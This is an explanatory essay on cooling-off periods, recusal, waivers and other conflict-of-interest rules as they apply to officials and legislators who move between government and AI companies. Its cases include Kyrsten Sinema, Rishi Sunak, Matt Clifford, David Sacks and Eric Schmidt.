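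House members report job negotiations to the ethics committee in confidence. The filing becomes public only if the job creates a conflict that requires the member to step aside from the matters affected. Senators must file a public disclosure from the start, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020). They also may not negotiate for a job that involves lobbying until voters have elected their successor.

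The Senate's rule is more open but applies later in job talks. The House committee considers negotiations to have begun once both sides show active interest, even if nobody has mentioned terms. The Senate committee considers them to have begun only once an employer has made an offer and the senator is discussing its terms. If a second interview with an AI company went well but no offer had followed, a House member might have to report the talks, but a senator would not. Neither would have to report that they privately expected AI companies to call after they retired.

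### Kyrsten Sinema and the Chandler data centre

Kyrsten Sinema, an independent from Arizona, left the Senate in January 2025, so she may not lobby Congress until January 2027. In March 2025 she joined Hogan Lovells, a law and lobbying firm. She told Bloomberg Government that the new administration and Congress offered "a real opportunity for disruptive technologies to move forward" (*Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema Joins Hogan Lovells DC Office*, 2025). The firm first placed her in its regulatory and intellectual property group, but its profile of her, *Senator Kyrsten Sinema*, now lists her in the government relations practice. She told reporters she was not registering as a lobbyist, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Emails Reveal Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema As Lobbyist, Contrary To Claims*.

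Her best-documented work since then concerned an AI data centre that a New York company, Active Infrastructure, wanted to build in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler. Phoenix New Times' *Kyrsten Sinema is getting paid to push for a Chandler data center* describes emails the newspaper obtained from the city, including a June 2025 reminder of a meeting between a council member, Sinema and the company's chief executive. In July she thanked council members individually for giving time to "our AI data center project."

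On October 15, Sinema told Chandler's planning commission that she was there for Active Infrastructure and was "working hand-in-glove with the Trump administration," according to The Copper Courier's *Sinema lobbies for Chandler data center, says she’s working with Trump administration* (2025). Phoenix New Times, which is openly hostile to her, reports that she named only her AI Infrastructure Coalition when she addressed the city council and warned that "federal preemption is coming." She did not respond to its questions about her activities. In public, she defended the project on the basis of jobs. Deseret News (2025) reports that she argued three call centres in the area would close within five years and nearby computing power would attract the companies to replace them.

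None of these contacts falls under the federal ban, which covers contacts with members and employees of Congress, not city councils. Arizona requires people who lobby the legislature or state agencies to register, but Phoenix New Times found that this law does not cover cities and that Chandler has no registration rule of its own. The federal ban doesn't cover the White House or federal agencies either. A former senator may press the administration to override state AI laws as soon as she leaves office, but asking a senator to vote for the same policy on the coalition's behalf would be an offence.

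The coalition's public campaigning is also outside the ban. Sinema launched the coalition in November 2025 with Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, and its backers include Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to E&E News' *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle*. Graves also left Congress in January 2025, but as a former House member he could lobby his old colleagues a year earlier than she could.

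Being a former senator does not seem to have helped Sinema in Chandler. Phoenix New Times counted 12 emails to the city about the project before her October remarks, seven of them opposed. Among the emails it obtained from afterwards, 36 opposed the project and four supported it. The council unanimously rejected the project in December (Plautz, 2025, *Arizona city rejects data center after AI lobbying push*). Axios' *Chandler's data center vote triggers national progressive praise* (2025) called the dispute a referendum on AI and on Sinema herself.

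*Kyrsten Sinema Has Become Schrödinger's Lobbyist* (Burke, 2026) makes a more serious allegation about a former member of Congress. It argues that Sinema has used her lack of formal registration to make a mockery of the lobbying rules. This is an accusation published by the Revolving Door Project, not a finding by the Justice Department or the Senate. A photograph with the article shows Sinema arriving at the Capitol during votes on November 12, 2026. Former members may visit and socialise with old colleagues, but even silent attendance at a meeting about a client's business could count as an attempt to influence them. Whether her visit was allowed therefore depends on whom she spoke to, on whose behalf, and what she wanted them to do.

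Whether former senators comply with section 207 is largely separate from whether they register as lobbyists. The House committee warns that an activity can be illegal without counting as "lobbying" under the registration law, so a former senator who never registered could still break section 207 with a single phone call. A former senator who registered and lobbied only the executive branch would not break it.

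Other former members have taken AI work, both before and after the time limit expired. Fang's *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists* lists Laphonza Butler, who left the Senate in December 2024 and became a consultant to OpenAI. A consultant under a ban may give advice but may not contact Congress, and Fang does not accuse her of breaking the rule. Richard Burr, who left the Senate in January 2023, later registered to lobby for Lazarus AI, which sells to the Defense Department.

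### Rishi Sunak and Anthropic

Britain reviews jobs individually, and its Business Appointment Rules require ministers to seek advice before taking up most outside work in the two years after they leave office. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave that advice, examining what the applicant had done in government and recommending conditions. The Ministerial Code required ministers to follow the committee's advice, but the conditions were not legally binding.

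Rishi Sunak asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments about seven posts, including roles at Goldman Sachs and Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the committee's *Sunak, Rishi*. As prime minister, he had made AI safety a priority, led the push for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and announced what became the AI Security Institute. He proposed to work part-time for Anthropic as a paid senior adviser on economic and geopolitical trends. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on that role, the committee considered whether the job might be a reward for decisions he had made, whether he had information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage, and whether the company would gain special access to government.

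The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic at one roundtable, in May 2023, alongside other AI companies. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and the company's agreements with the government came after he left. By his own account, Anthropic approached him only after he also stepped down as leader of the opposition. He attributed the offer to his background in finance and technology and his grasp of world affairs, rather than to his time in office.

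This is reasonable evidence against a bargain with Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against a general hope of working in the AI industry, because such a hope would not appear in a list of meetings. The committee noted that his policies could seem to benefit a company like Anthropic, directly or indirectly. There may also be a selection effect, since a company worried about AI risks might want a former leader who had already taken them seriously.

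The committee noted that Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, in a field that changes quickly and under a new government, but it still thought it hard to show that everything he knew was obsolete. It was most concerned about his access to government, because companies were lobbying heavily over how to regulate AI. It thought that if Sunak started any contact with the government for Anthropic, he could not avoid appearing to lobby. It set five conditions, which Anthropic agreed to respect. The examples here are invented.

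| Condition | Example of what it rules out | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use or disclose privileged information from ministerial office | Telling Anthropic what another leader said privately about AI rules | None |
| Do not lobby the British government for Anthropic, or use government contacts to help it | Asking a minister to drop a clause from an AI bill | July 2026 |
| Do not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts that involve the government or its work | Suggesting a price for supplying a chatbot to a ministry | July 2026 |
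| Advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflict with his time as prime minister | Advising on a policy that he had developed in office | July 2026 |
| Do not initiate any engagement with the government for Anthropic | Inviting an official to a company dinner | July 2026 |

These conditions are stricter than American law on private advice. A former senator may privately advise an AI company on how to persuade Congress, but Sunak could not advise Anthropic, even privately, on government contracts or on policies he had shaped. However, an American who breaks section 207 can go to prison, while Sunak would have faced no criminal penalty for ignoring the British conditions.

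Sunak also told the committee that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. That would remove most of his personal financial interest in the job, though he could still gain influence in the industry and his charity would benefit. The committee recorded the pledge but did not make it one of the conditions.

### The Microsoft letter

Sunak took a similar role at Microsoft and promised to give that salary to the same charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft set almost identical conditions, although he had many more connections with the company. He had announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain in November 2023 and recorded a video interview with its co-founder, Bill Gates. He had also had a one-to-one meeting with OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft.

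Microsoft also had far more business with the government than Anthropic did. The committee put expected spending under a 2024 agreement with Microsoft at about £9 billion over five years, while Anthropic had a non-binding agreement to explore uses of AI in public services. Even so, the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably think Sunak had made specific decisions in anticipation of the Microsoft job. In the same letter, it described a competition law, passed while he was prime minister, that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business.

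The similar conditions suggest that the committee gave most weight to the former prime minister's unusual access and the companies' strong interest in AI policy, which were common to both cases. This approach is consistent, but it means that readers can learn little from the conditions about how close he had been to either company. The meetings and contracts in the annexes are more informative.

### After the British conditions lapsed

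Four of the five conditions on Sunak's Anthropic role ended in July 2026. A month earlier, *Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026) still described him as an adviser to the company and reported that it had blocked him, among others, from using its most advanced models. Since July, the Business Appointment Rules have no longer stopped him from approaching ministers for Anthropic, though this is not evidence that he has done so. He must still protect privileged information, and a separate House of Commons ban on paid lobbying applies while he is an MP.

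On October 13, 2025, four days after publishing the Anthropic and Microsoft letters, the government closed the committee that had advised him. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles former senior officials. Critics had long called the old committee toothless because it could publish its disapproval of a former minister but could not impose a fine or block a job. The government said it would now ask former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance, which is normally a quarter of their annual ministerial salary, an amount that pay from an AI company could easily cover.

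### Rules in the European Union

For two years after leaving office, former European commissioners must tell the European Commission about new work and may not lobby it on subjects from their old portfolio. For former Commission presidents, the period is three years. Commissioners also have a treaty duty to behave with integrity and discretion when they accept new posts, and the EU's Court of Justice can take away their pension rights if they breach it. A commissioner who had worked on the AI Act could still join an AI company within those two years if the Commission did not object, but could not lobby the Commission about the act.

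The wait is much shorter for former members of the European Parliament, who since 2023 have not been allowed to lobby it for six months after they leave office. In France, the national ethics authority reviews former ministers' private work for three years after they leave office, and it used this power to place restrictions on Cédric O.

### Whether cooling-off periods work

In one of the few direct tests of such rules, published in 2014, the political scientists Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman studied congressional staff before and after a 2007 law tightened lobbying restrictions. They found that the change made the staff it covered less likely to become lobbyists. This is evidence that the rules affect careers, but it is less clear that they reduce influence, because a former staffer who gives strategic advice without registering as a lobbyist may not appear in the figures.

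Some federal employees apparently held down their own salaries to stay below the pay threshold that triggers these restrictions, so the restrictions seem to matter to the people they cover. But this also shows that a rule with a sharp threshold can miss those who most want to leave for industry.

A cooling-off period should do more to limit the use of confidential information than the use of contacts. In AI, confidential knowledge of a government's plans may lose much of its value in a year or two, but contacts last longer. A House member who leaves in January finishes her one-year ban halfway through the next Congress, when nearly all the colleagues who stayed on are still in office. A senator waits two years, but only about a third of Senate seats come up for election in that time. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists lost revenue when the senators they knew left office, so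 a ban would have to last much longer to remove most of the value of a senator's contacts.

The bans might still make a company less willing to pay for those contacts. Suppose an AI company would pay a former senator $500,000 a year for five years, or $2.5 million in total, to lobby her old colleagues. If it paid her nothing during a two-year ban, the total would fall by 40%, to $1.5 million. If it paid her half her salary for private advice during the ban, a senator hoping for the job could still expect $2 million, a drop of only 20%. In this invented case, allowing her to work behind the scenes halves the ban's effect on her pay.

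Longer bans would reduce the reward further, but they might also discourage able people from entering public service. In a 2012 study of American state utility commissioners, the economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that those in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, as intended. They also had less expertise and served for shorter periods. Although the study covered utility regulation rather than AI policy, its findings should worry any government that wants to hire people who could earn far more at a frontier developer.

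Congress has partly accepted this objection. Section 207 lets the director of the Office of Government Ethics waive the one-year ban for some senior executive positions if the ban makes it too hard to recruit qualified people and a waiver would not create a risk of undue influence. A ban also burdens some people more than others. An engineer who tests models for the government can return to research without contacting her old agency, so a lobbying ban affects her little. It is a much greater burden on someone whose best alternative to government work is lobbying. A rule against any work for AI companies would deter both.

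A bill from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Rick Scott would go much further than present law by imposing a lifetime ban on lobbying by former members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Rick Scott Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). It would also cover those who take money to influence lawmakers without registering (Wilkins, *Senators introduce ban on lawmakers becoming lobbyists*, 2026). Former members could no longer wait two years and then sell their access to Congress. As described, the ban would not have prevented Sinema from lobbying the council in Chandler.

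## Holding a public post and a private interest at the same time

Cooling-off periods begin when someone leaves office, so they don't cover officials who hold a private job or investment while still in a public post. Matt Clifford planned to keep chairing a British research agency after joining Anthropic. David Sacks shaped American AI policy while he and his firm kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies, and Eric Schmidt invested in AI start-ups while he led a federal commission on AI. Officials approved Clifford's and Sacks's arrangements in advance, and people close to Schmidt say he reported his investments to the government in confidence, so we can use these cases to judge how well the usual remedies work when people apply them.

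### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and waivers

Suppose an official at the Commerce Department owns $300,000 of shares in an AI developer when her office starts writing a rule on audits. She and the department have four main options:

| Remedy | What happens | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She reports the shares | Others can check her work with the interest in mind | She keeps the shares and still writes the rule |
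| Recusal | She steps aside from the rule | She cannot shape the rule to suit her shares | Colleagues may guess what she wants, and they lose her expertise |
| Divestment | She sells the shares | The rule can no longer change the value of her investments | Friendships in the industry, and any hope of a job there |
| Waiver | A superior permits her in writing to work on the rule | She runs no legal risk, and the department keeps her expertise | The financial interest |

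Disclosure makes the other remedies possible, because an ethics office cannot tell an official to sell shares it doesn't know about. An ethics official who finds a conflict in a disclosure report can negotiate a remedy with the person who filed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*. Some reports are public and others stay inside the government. The ethics office can act on a confidential report, but outsiders cannot judge whether it acted well.

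According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, recusal is often the right remedy, except when the work is central to the official's duties or nobody else can readily take it over. In those cases, her agency may tell her to sell the asset that creates the conflict. She can defer capital gains tax on the sale if she first gets a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics and reinvests the money in permitted property.

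An official who puts her assets in a blind trust instead of selling them still has a conflict of interest, because she knows what she put into it. Those original assets count as a conflict until the trustee sells them or their value falls below $1,000.

Agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal nor a sale of the asset is reasonable. A waiver lets the official keep the financial interest and act despite it without penalty, so the public's protection depends on how carefully the agency judged the risk.

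### The American law on officials' financial interests

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009), makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work personally and substantially on a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as well as making decisions. The law also treats some other interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and any organisation that employs her or has her on its board. The president and vice president are exempt.

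Section 208 applies only to particular matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) explains that the term covers action focused on specific people or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons," but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. Section 208 therefore covers more than the permanent lobbying ban in section 207, which applies only to matters with specific parties, such as contracts. An audit rule for a handful of frontier developers would probably be a particular matter, while a national strategy for using AI in schools, hospitals and factories probably would not.

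The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest, which means a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss. A speech urging Congress to take AI risks seriously seems to fail both tests. An official with AI investments can thus argue for or against regulation in general terms, and section 208 applies only when she starts to work on a specific rule.

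Under Section 208, once an official is negotiating with an AI company or has an arrangement to join it, the company's financial interests count as hers. If she has an interview there on Monday, she may not comment on Tuesday on an audit rule that would affect the company. The government's conduct rules apply even earlier, when an official sends an employer an unsolicited application or answers an approach with anything other than a refusal. The STOCK Act also requires senior officials to step aside if job talks create even the appearance of a conflict. As in Congress, merely hoping for such a job triggers none of these rules.

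Many outside experts join the government as special government employees, a category for people who work no more than 130 days in any period of 365. The category lets a scientist or investor advise the government without giving up a career. Unlike most full-time officials, these employees may keep a private salary even if it is payment for their government work. Section 208 still applies to them.

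Section 208 provides for two kinds of individual waiver. An official can receive the ordinary kind if she discloses the interest in full and whoever appointed her decides in writing that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect her work. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the appointing official can instead certify that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict, so even a very large interest can be waived if her services are valuable enough.

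Prosecutors rarely use section 208. TRAC Reports, which compiles federal prosecution records, counted two prosecutions under it in fiscal year 2026. The low number could mean that ethics offices settle most conflicts early, or that many violations go undetected.

### Why members of Congress fall outside it

Section 208 does not cover members of Congress. The headings in the United States Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) show that other sections of the same chapter apply to them. Section 203, for example, forbids them to take pay for representing someone before a federal agency.

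A Commerce Department official who owns $300,000 of shares in a company could go to prison for drafting an audit rule that affects it. A House member with the same shares could write the same rule into a bill, argue for it in committee and vote for it. One reason for the difference is that a department can give the work to another employee, while a member of Congress has no substitute.

Several weaker rules apply to members instead. The bribery law covers them. The House largely lets its members decide whether an interest is direct enough to keep them from voting. A Senate rule bars senators from using their position to advance legislation if a principal purpose is to enrich only themselves, their families or a limited class to which they belong. An AI safety bill would rarely fall under that rule, because its sponsor could point to a public purpose. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the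 law, members' annual financial reports must also list outside positions and any agreement for future employment.

Congress is much stricter about its members' outside work than about their investments. Members may earn only a little over $30,000 a year from other jobs and may not take pay for sitting on a company's board, but the law sets no limit on what they make from shares. So a senator could not draw a full salary from Anthropic. Britain is more permissive about outside work, which allowed Rishi Sunak to become a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft while he was still an MP.

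### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Clifford became the first chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in July 2022. ARIA spends public money on high-risk research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science. Clifford also advised Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI and devised the government's AI action plan, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He left the advisory role in 2025 but stayed at ARIA.

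McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, told Parliament by letter that officials learned on July 31, 2026 of Clifford's plan to work for Anthropic and then assessed whether he could remain as ARIA's chair. They applied the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019), which requires board members to inform the department before they take another job. Clifford seems to have met that requirement, since officials knew a month before the public did. In August, officials agreed conditions with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant.

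The code is harder to satisfy on the conflict itself. It instructs board members to ensure that no conflict "arises, or could reasonably be perceived to arise," between their public duties and private interests. Read literally, that would have ruled out Clifford's plan. But the code also explains how to withdraw from a discussion when there is a conflict, which suggests that a chair may have one as long as he manages it, and the officials evidently read it that way.

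Anthropic and Clifford announced on September 2 that he would be managing director of international affairs and lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He told his followers that the decisions that shape AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that Anthropic took this seriously (The Stack). Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any matters involving the company (MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

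Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She described Clifford's new post as a global lobbying role and called his plan to keep both jobs "a clear conflict of interest." She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

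Clifford decided on September 6 to resign and announced it the next day. The chair of a second committee, Liam Byrne, then asked the government to publish its assessment and say whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to the public (Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)). Neither Byrne nor Onwurah accused Clifford of misusing his post or of giving Anthropic anything.

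Clifford wrote that he had decided to resign so that his new role would not become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work," but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026) observed in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the same facts fit both accounts. The dates suggest that the criticism mattered, because on September 2 he still meant to keep both posts. But he could have chosen to leave because of the criticism, and McDonald also described the resignation as Clifford's decision.

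He did not leave at once. The business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor, according to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The department added stricter conditions for those two months. McDonald's letter describes both sets:

| Subject | Terms agreed in August | Terms for the transition to November 6 |
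|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Step aside from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Step aside from discussions and decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit |
| Information | Safeguards against using what he learned at ARIA to Anthropic's advantage | The same, and keep sensitive government information confidential; ARIA must also take care over what it shares about Anthropic and the AI sector |
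| Partnerships | No separate term | No new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and he must step aside from any discussion of them |
| Use of the post | No separate term | Do not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile |
| Anthropic's public positions | No separate term | Consider whether they conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early |
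| Checks | The department keeps the terms under review | ARIA reports to the department every two weeks on any use of the terms |

ARIA does not write AI laws, so the conflict was mainly about research money and inside information. The term on public positions is the most relevant to the politics of regulation. If Anthropic had asked Britain to make audits compulsory that autumn, ministers might have given the request more weight than the same request from a rival, because Clifford, Anthropic's head of international affairs, also chaired one of their own agencies. This could have happened even if he had never mentioned the request to them.

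### How much of ARIA's work its chair could avoid

Recusal could protect ARIA only if someone could identify which decisions affected Anthropic, and the descriptions of Clifford's recusal differ on which decisions it covered. Anthropic described it as applying to matters involving the company, which would cover a contract to buy its software and little else. The August terms covered any decision that "could be considered to benefit Anthropic." The later terms covered the whole AI sector, but only where Anthropic might gain disproportionately.

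ARIA has funded research on cheaper hardware for training AI. A programme on this subject wouldn't involve Anthropic directly, so Clifford could have taken part under the company's description. Under a strict reading of the August terms, he would have had to step aside because Anthropic buys a great deal of computing power. Under the September terms, he might have been free to take part, since cheaper hardware would also help OpenAI and Google. The September terms were tougher overall, but they may have been looser than the August terms on a decision like this.

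Onwurah wrote that much of ARIA's research was "AI-related or AI-enabled," though she gave no figure. Suppose, for illustration, that the board makes 40 funding decisions in a year. Two involve Anthropic, ten more fund research on AI, and another 12 fund projects that use AI as a tool, such as a climate model. A chair who avoided only the decisions involving Anthropic would miss 5% of the total. If he also avoided AI research, he would miss 30%, and if he avoided everything that used AI, he would miss 60%. With the narrowest recusal, he could do his job but would still take part in most of the decisions that worried Onwurah. With the broadest, he would miss too many decisions to function as chair.

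Even a wide recusal would leave the chair some influence over AI research, because programmes compete for the same budget. If he persuades the board to spend less on neurotechnology, more money remains for AI, even if he is absent when the board allocates it. He also has a say in the agency's overall strategy, and it is hard to separate the parts that concern AI from the rest.

Recusal does even less to prevent the use of inside information. The chair of a research funder can learn which ideas look promising long before anyone publishes them. Clifford's terms told him not to use such knowledge for Anthropic, but if he later advised the company to work with a certain laboratory, nobody could easily tell whether the idea came from an ARIA paper or from a conversation at a conference. The reports every two weeks could record when he left a meeting, but not what he remembered from the meetings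 he stayed in.

The ban on new partnerships protected ARIA from favouritism without relying on Clifford's judgment, but it restricted the agency's work because of his conflict. An ARIA researcher with a good reason to work with Anthropic would have had to wait until November. A two-month delay is minor, but the same ban would have been much more harmful if it had lasted for another full term as chair.

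By the American ethics office's standard, recusal is a poor remedy when a conflict touches work central to someone's job. That standard did not bind ARIA, a British agency, but it fits the case well because, as AI spread through ARIA's research, a conflict over one company could grow into a conflict over much of the agency's work. McDonald expressed confidence in the transition terms and asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's processes. He did not answer Onwurah's hardest question, which was when a conflict would be too serious for recusal.

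### David Sacks's waivers

The White House gave David Sacks permission to act despite his private interests. Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and served as a special government employee. Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out in a critical letter that only this status allowed him to keep working for Craft and taking its pay while he was in government.

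David Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one in March for cryptocurrency and one in June for AI, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. The March memo waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes it. That phrase covers rules for the whole industry but not, for example, a contract with one company. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites the ordinary waiver provision as the memo's basis, so the White House had to find that his remaining interest was too small to be likely to affect his work. It could not argue instead that his expertise outweighed the conflict.

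Sacks sold holdings that included Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. Public documents showed that he and his firm, Craft, still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That count is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, because it combines his own investments with his firm's and because a firm with ties to AI might build models or might sell accounting software that includes a chatbot.

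Sacks opposed much of the AI regulation American states had passed. He helped shape the executive order of December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration considered onerous, and called for a single national framework instead. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same measure. Many start-ups would probably save money if they had fewer state laws to follow, so the order could plausibly have raised the value of investments like Craft's. Someone with no investments could also support the policy, for instance out of concern that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down.

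Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. She said they lacked rigorous and objective analysis, which readers can check against the memos. She also said they were meant to let Sacks profit from his position, but his list of investments cannot prove that motive.

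Sacks replied on his podcast that he had divested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in positions at substantial cost to his net worth. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. His point about cost has some force. As a special government employee, he could not use the tax relief available to other officials who sell assets, and he could have stayed in venture capital if he had wanted only to get richer.

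But the amount an official sells does not show how much he still holds. If an investor with $500 million in technology companies sells $300 million, he has given up a lot but still has $200 million at stake in the policies he writes. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring than usual, because The Lever reported that Trump had dismissed the office's director a month before the March waiver. The White House counsel, who has the power to grant waivers to White House staff, works for the same president as they do.

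Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted tighter control of AI and lobbied against Sacks's policies. He told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest were not his main objection: "My bigger problem is his judgment." Sacks's investments do not determine whether Bannon was right about his judgment. Likewise, if an official kept shares in an auditing firm and argued for compulsory audits, the shares would not determine whether the official's judgment was sound.

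Sacks no longer holds the White House post. In September 2025, Warren's office asked whether he had already exceeded the 130-day limit for special government employees. According to AI Directory, he later said he had stopped being one after reaching the limit. He still advises the president. In July 2026, the Revolving Door Project listed him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel of experts.

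### Eric Schmidt's AI commission

Outside panels usually work under looser rules, because governments set them up to hear from people with experience in the industry. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how America could stay ahead of its rivals. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior figures from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

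CNBC investigated Schmidt's investments in an October 2022 article, which Newsio reposted. Five months after his appointment to the commission, he invested in Beacon, a start-up that used AI in freight logistics. By the time the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any law or ethics rule. People close to him said he had disclosed the investments in a filing to the government, but the filing was confidential and his biography on the commission's website did not mention them.

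The commission had far more influence than most advisory bodies. It recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI and drafted legislation to accompany its reports, and Congress passed some of that legislation word for word. Schmidt said in 2021 that handing lawmakers a hundred pages of ready-made text was "actually working." An adviser normally has less discretion than an official because someone else makes the decision, but that safeguard weakens when Congress adopts the adviser's text unchanged.

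Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, argued that a technology billionaire will always conclude that the answer is more money for his investments. The commission's recommendations are consistent with his argument, but also with a sincere fear of China, which the commission gave as its reason and many people without AI investments shared. Schmidt's spokesperson said Schmidt had complied with every rule.

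Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, accepted that Schmidt's investments were legal but still considered them "absolutely a conflict of interest." He suggested that Schmidt could have told the public about them, released his whole disclosure report, or stopped investing in AI while he was chair. If Schmidt had told the public, the commission would still have had his expertise, and members of Congress who read its call for $40 billion would have known that its chair had his own money in the industry.

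## Legislators who create an office they might later hold

Unlike Eric Schmidt, a legislator who writes an AI bill may have no investments in AI. She could still gain from the bill if it creates a public post she could later hold, such as head of a new regulator.

A legislator has a conflict of interest if she can still shape a bill that creates an office and has a realistic prospect of holding that office. She might then prefer a new agency to a simple ban, or to an existing agency that could do the same work. She might also make the new agency's head hard to dismiss, or write qualifications that few people besides her could meet.

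The same events can happen without any such influence. A legislator who has spent two years negotiating an audit clause knows why each word is there and how companies might try to get around it, and a president may appoint her simply for that knowledge. The difference is whether she hoped for the post when she wrote the bill, which the appointment alone does not show.

Most legislators have only a small chance of getting any particular post. Suppose a sponsor thinks her bill has a one in five chance of passing, and that she would then have a one in 20 chance of getting the job. Her overall chance is one in 100. If she adds a requirement that the regulator's head have experience writing AI laws, her chance of getting the job once the bill passes might rise to one in four, and her overall chance to one in 20. These figures are invented, but they suggest that clauses about who qualifies for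 the post deserve closer scrutiny than the proposal to create a regulator.

### The Ineligibility Clause

The Ineligibility Clause of the US Constitution (Article I, section 6, clause 2) bars each senator and representative, "during the Time for which he was elected," from appointment to "any civil Office under the Authority of the United States" that was created, or whose pay and benefits were increased, during that time. This temporarily removes the reward for creating an office one might later hold, so nobody has to judge a legislator's motive.

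Resigning from Congress does not lift the bar, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Ineligibility Clause*. A neighbouring provision stops members from holding a federal office and their seat at the same time, but they can comply by resigning, according to the foundation's *The Incompatibility Clause*.

An early case closely resembles the present worry about AI. William Paterson, a senator from New Jersey, helped draft the Judiciary Act of 1789 and wrote the section that created the seats for the Supreme Court's associate justices. He left the Senate in 1790 to become governor. President Washington nominated him to one of those seats on February 27, 1793, then realised that Paterson's original Senate term had a few days left. Washington declared the nomination void and resubmitted it on March 4, when the term was over.

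*The Ineligibility Clause's Lost History*, a 2010 note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that Washington followed the clause's text but took a narrow view of its spirit. Paterson had also supported the administration in Congress, so the seat could have been a reward. But he knew the new court system as well as almost anyone, which would have been a good reason to choose him anyway.

### The wider ban that the Convention dropped

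The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 at first agreed on a much wider ban that would have barred members of Congress from every federal office, new or old, during their terms, and senators for another year after that. Pierce Butler of South Carolina said men entered the British Parliament to get offices for themselves or their friends. George Mason of Virginia thought a wide ban would keep out "office-hunters."

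Among the opponents, James Wilson feared that the government would be unable to draw on the talent in Congress, and Charles Pinckney said that Congress would no longer attract the ablest men. Elbridge Gerry answered that if men would serve in Congress only for the prospect of such offices, "our situation is deplorable indeed."

James Madison proposed the compromise that became the clause. He thought the worst evils were "the unnecessary creation of offices, and increase of salaries," and that a ban limited to those cases would remove the main temptation while leaving other posts open. His motion lost eight states to two in June. A similar motion passed five to four in September, but the surviving notes are too sparse to explain why the votes changed.

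Madison's argument was about offices that the public did not need. If a country does need an AI regulator, the clause still prevents the legislators who voted to create it from running it during their terms, even those who would run it well. The delegates accepted this drawback for new offices but not for existing ones.

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1833 that the clause was meant to remove "any improper bias in the vote of the representative." Justia's *Disabilities of Members* quotes his warning that the clause did not fully carry out its principle. A member whose term is almost over can vote to create an office and take it soon afterwards, so the prospect of the office can influence that vote as much as if the clause did not exist.

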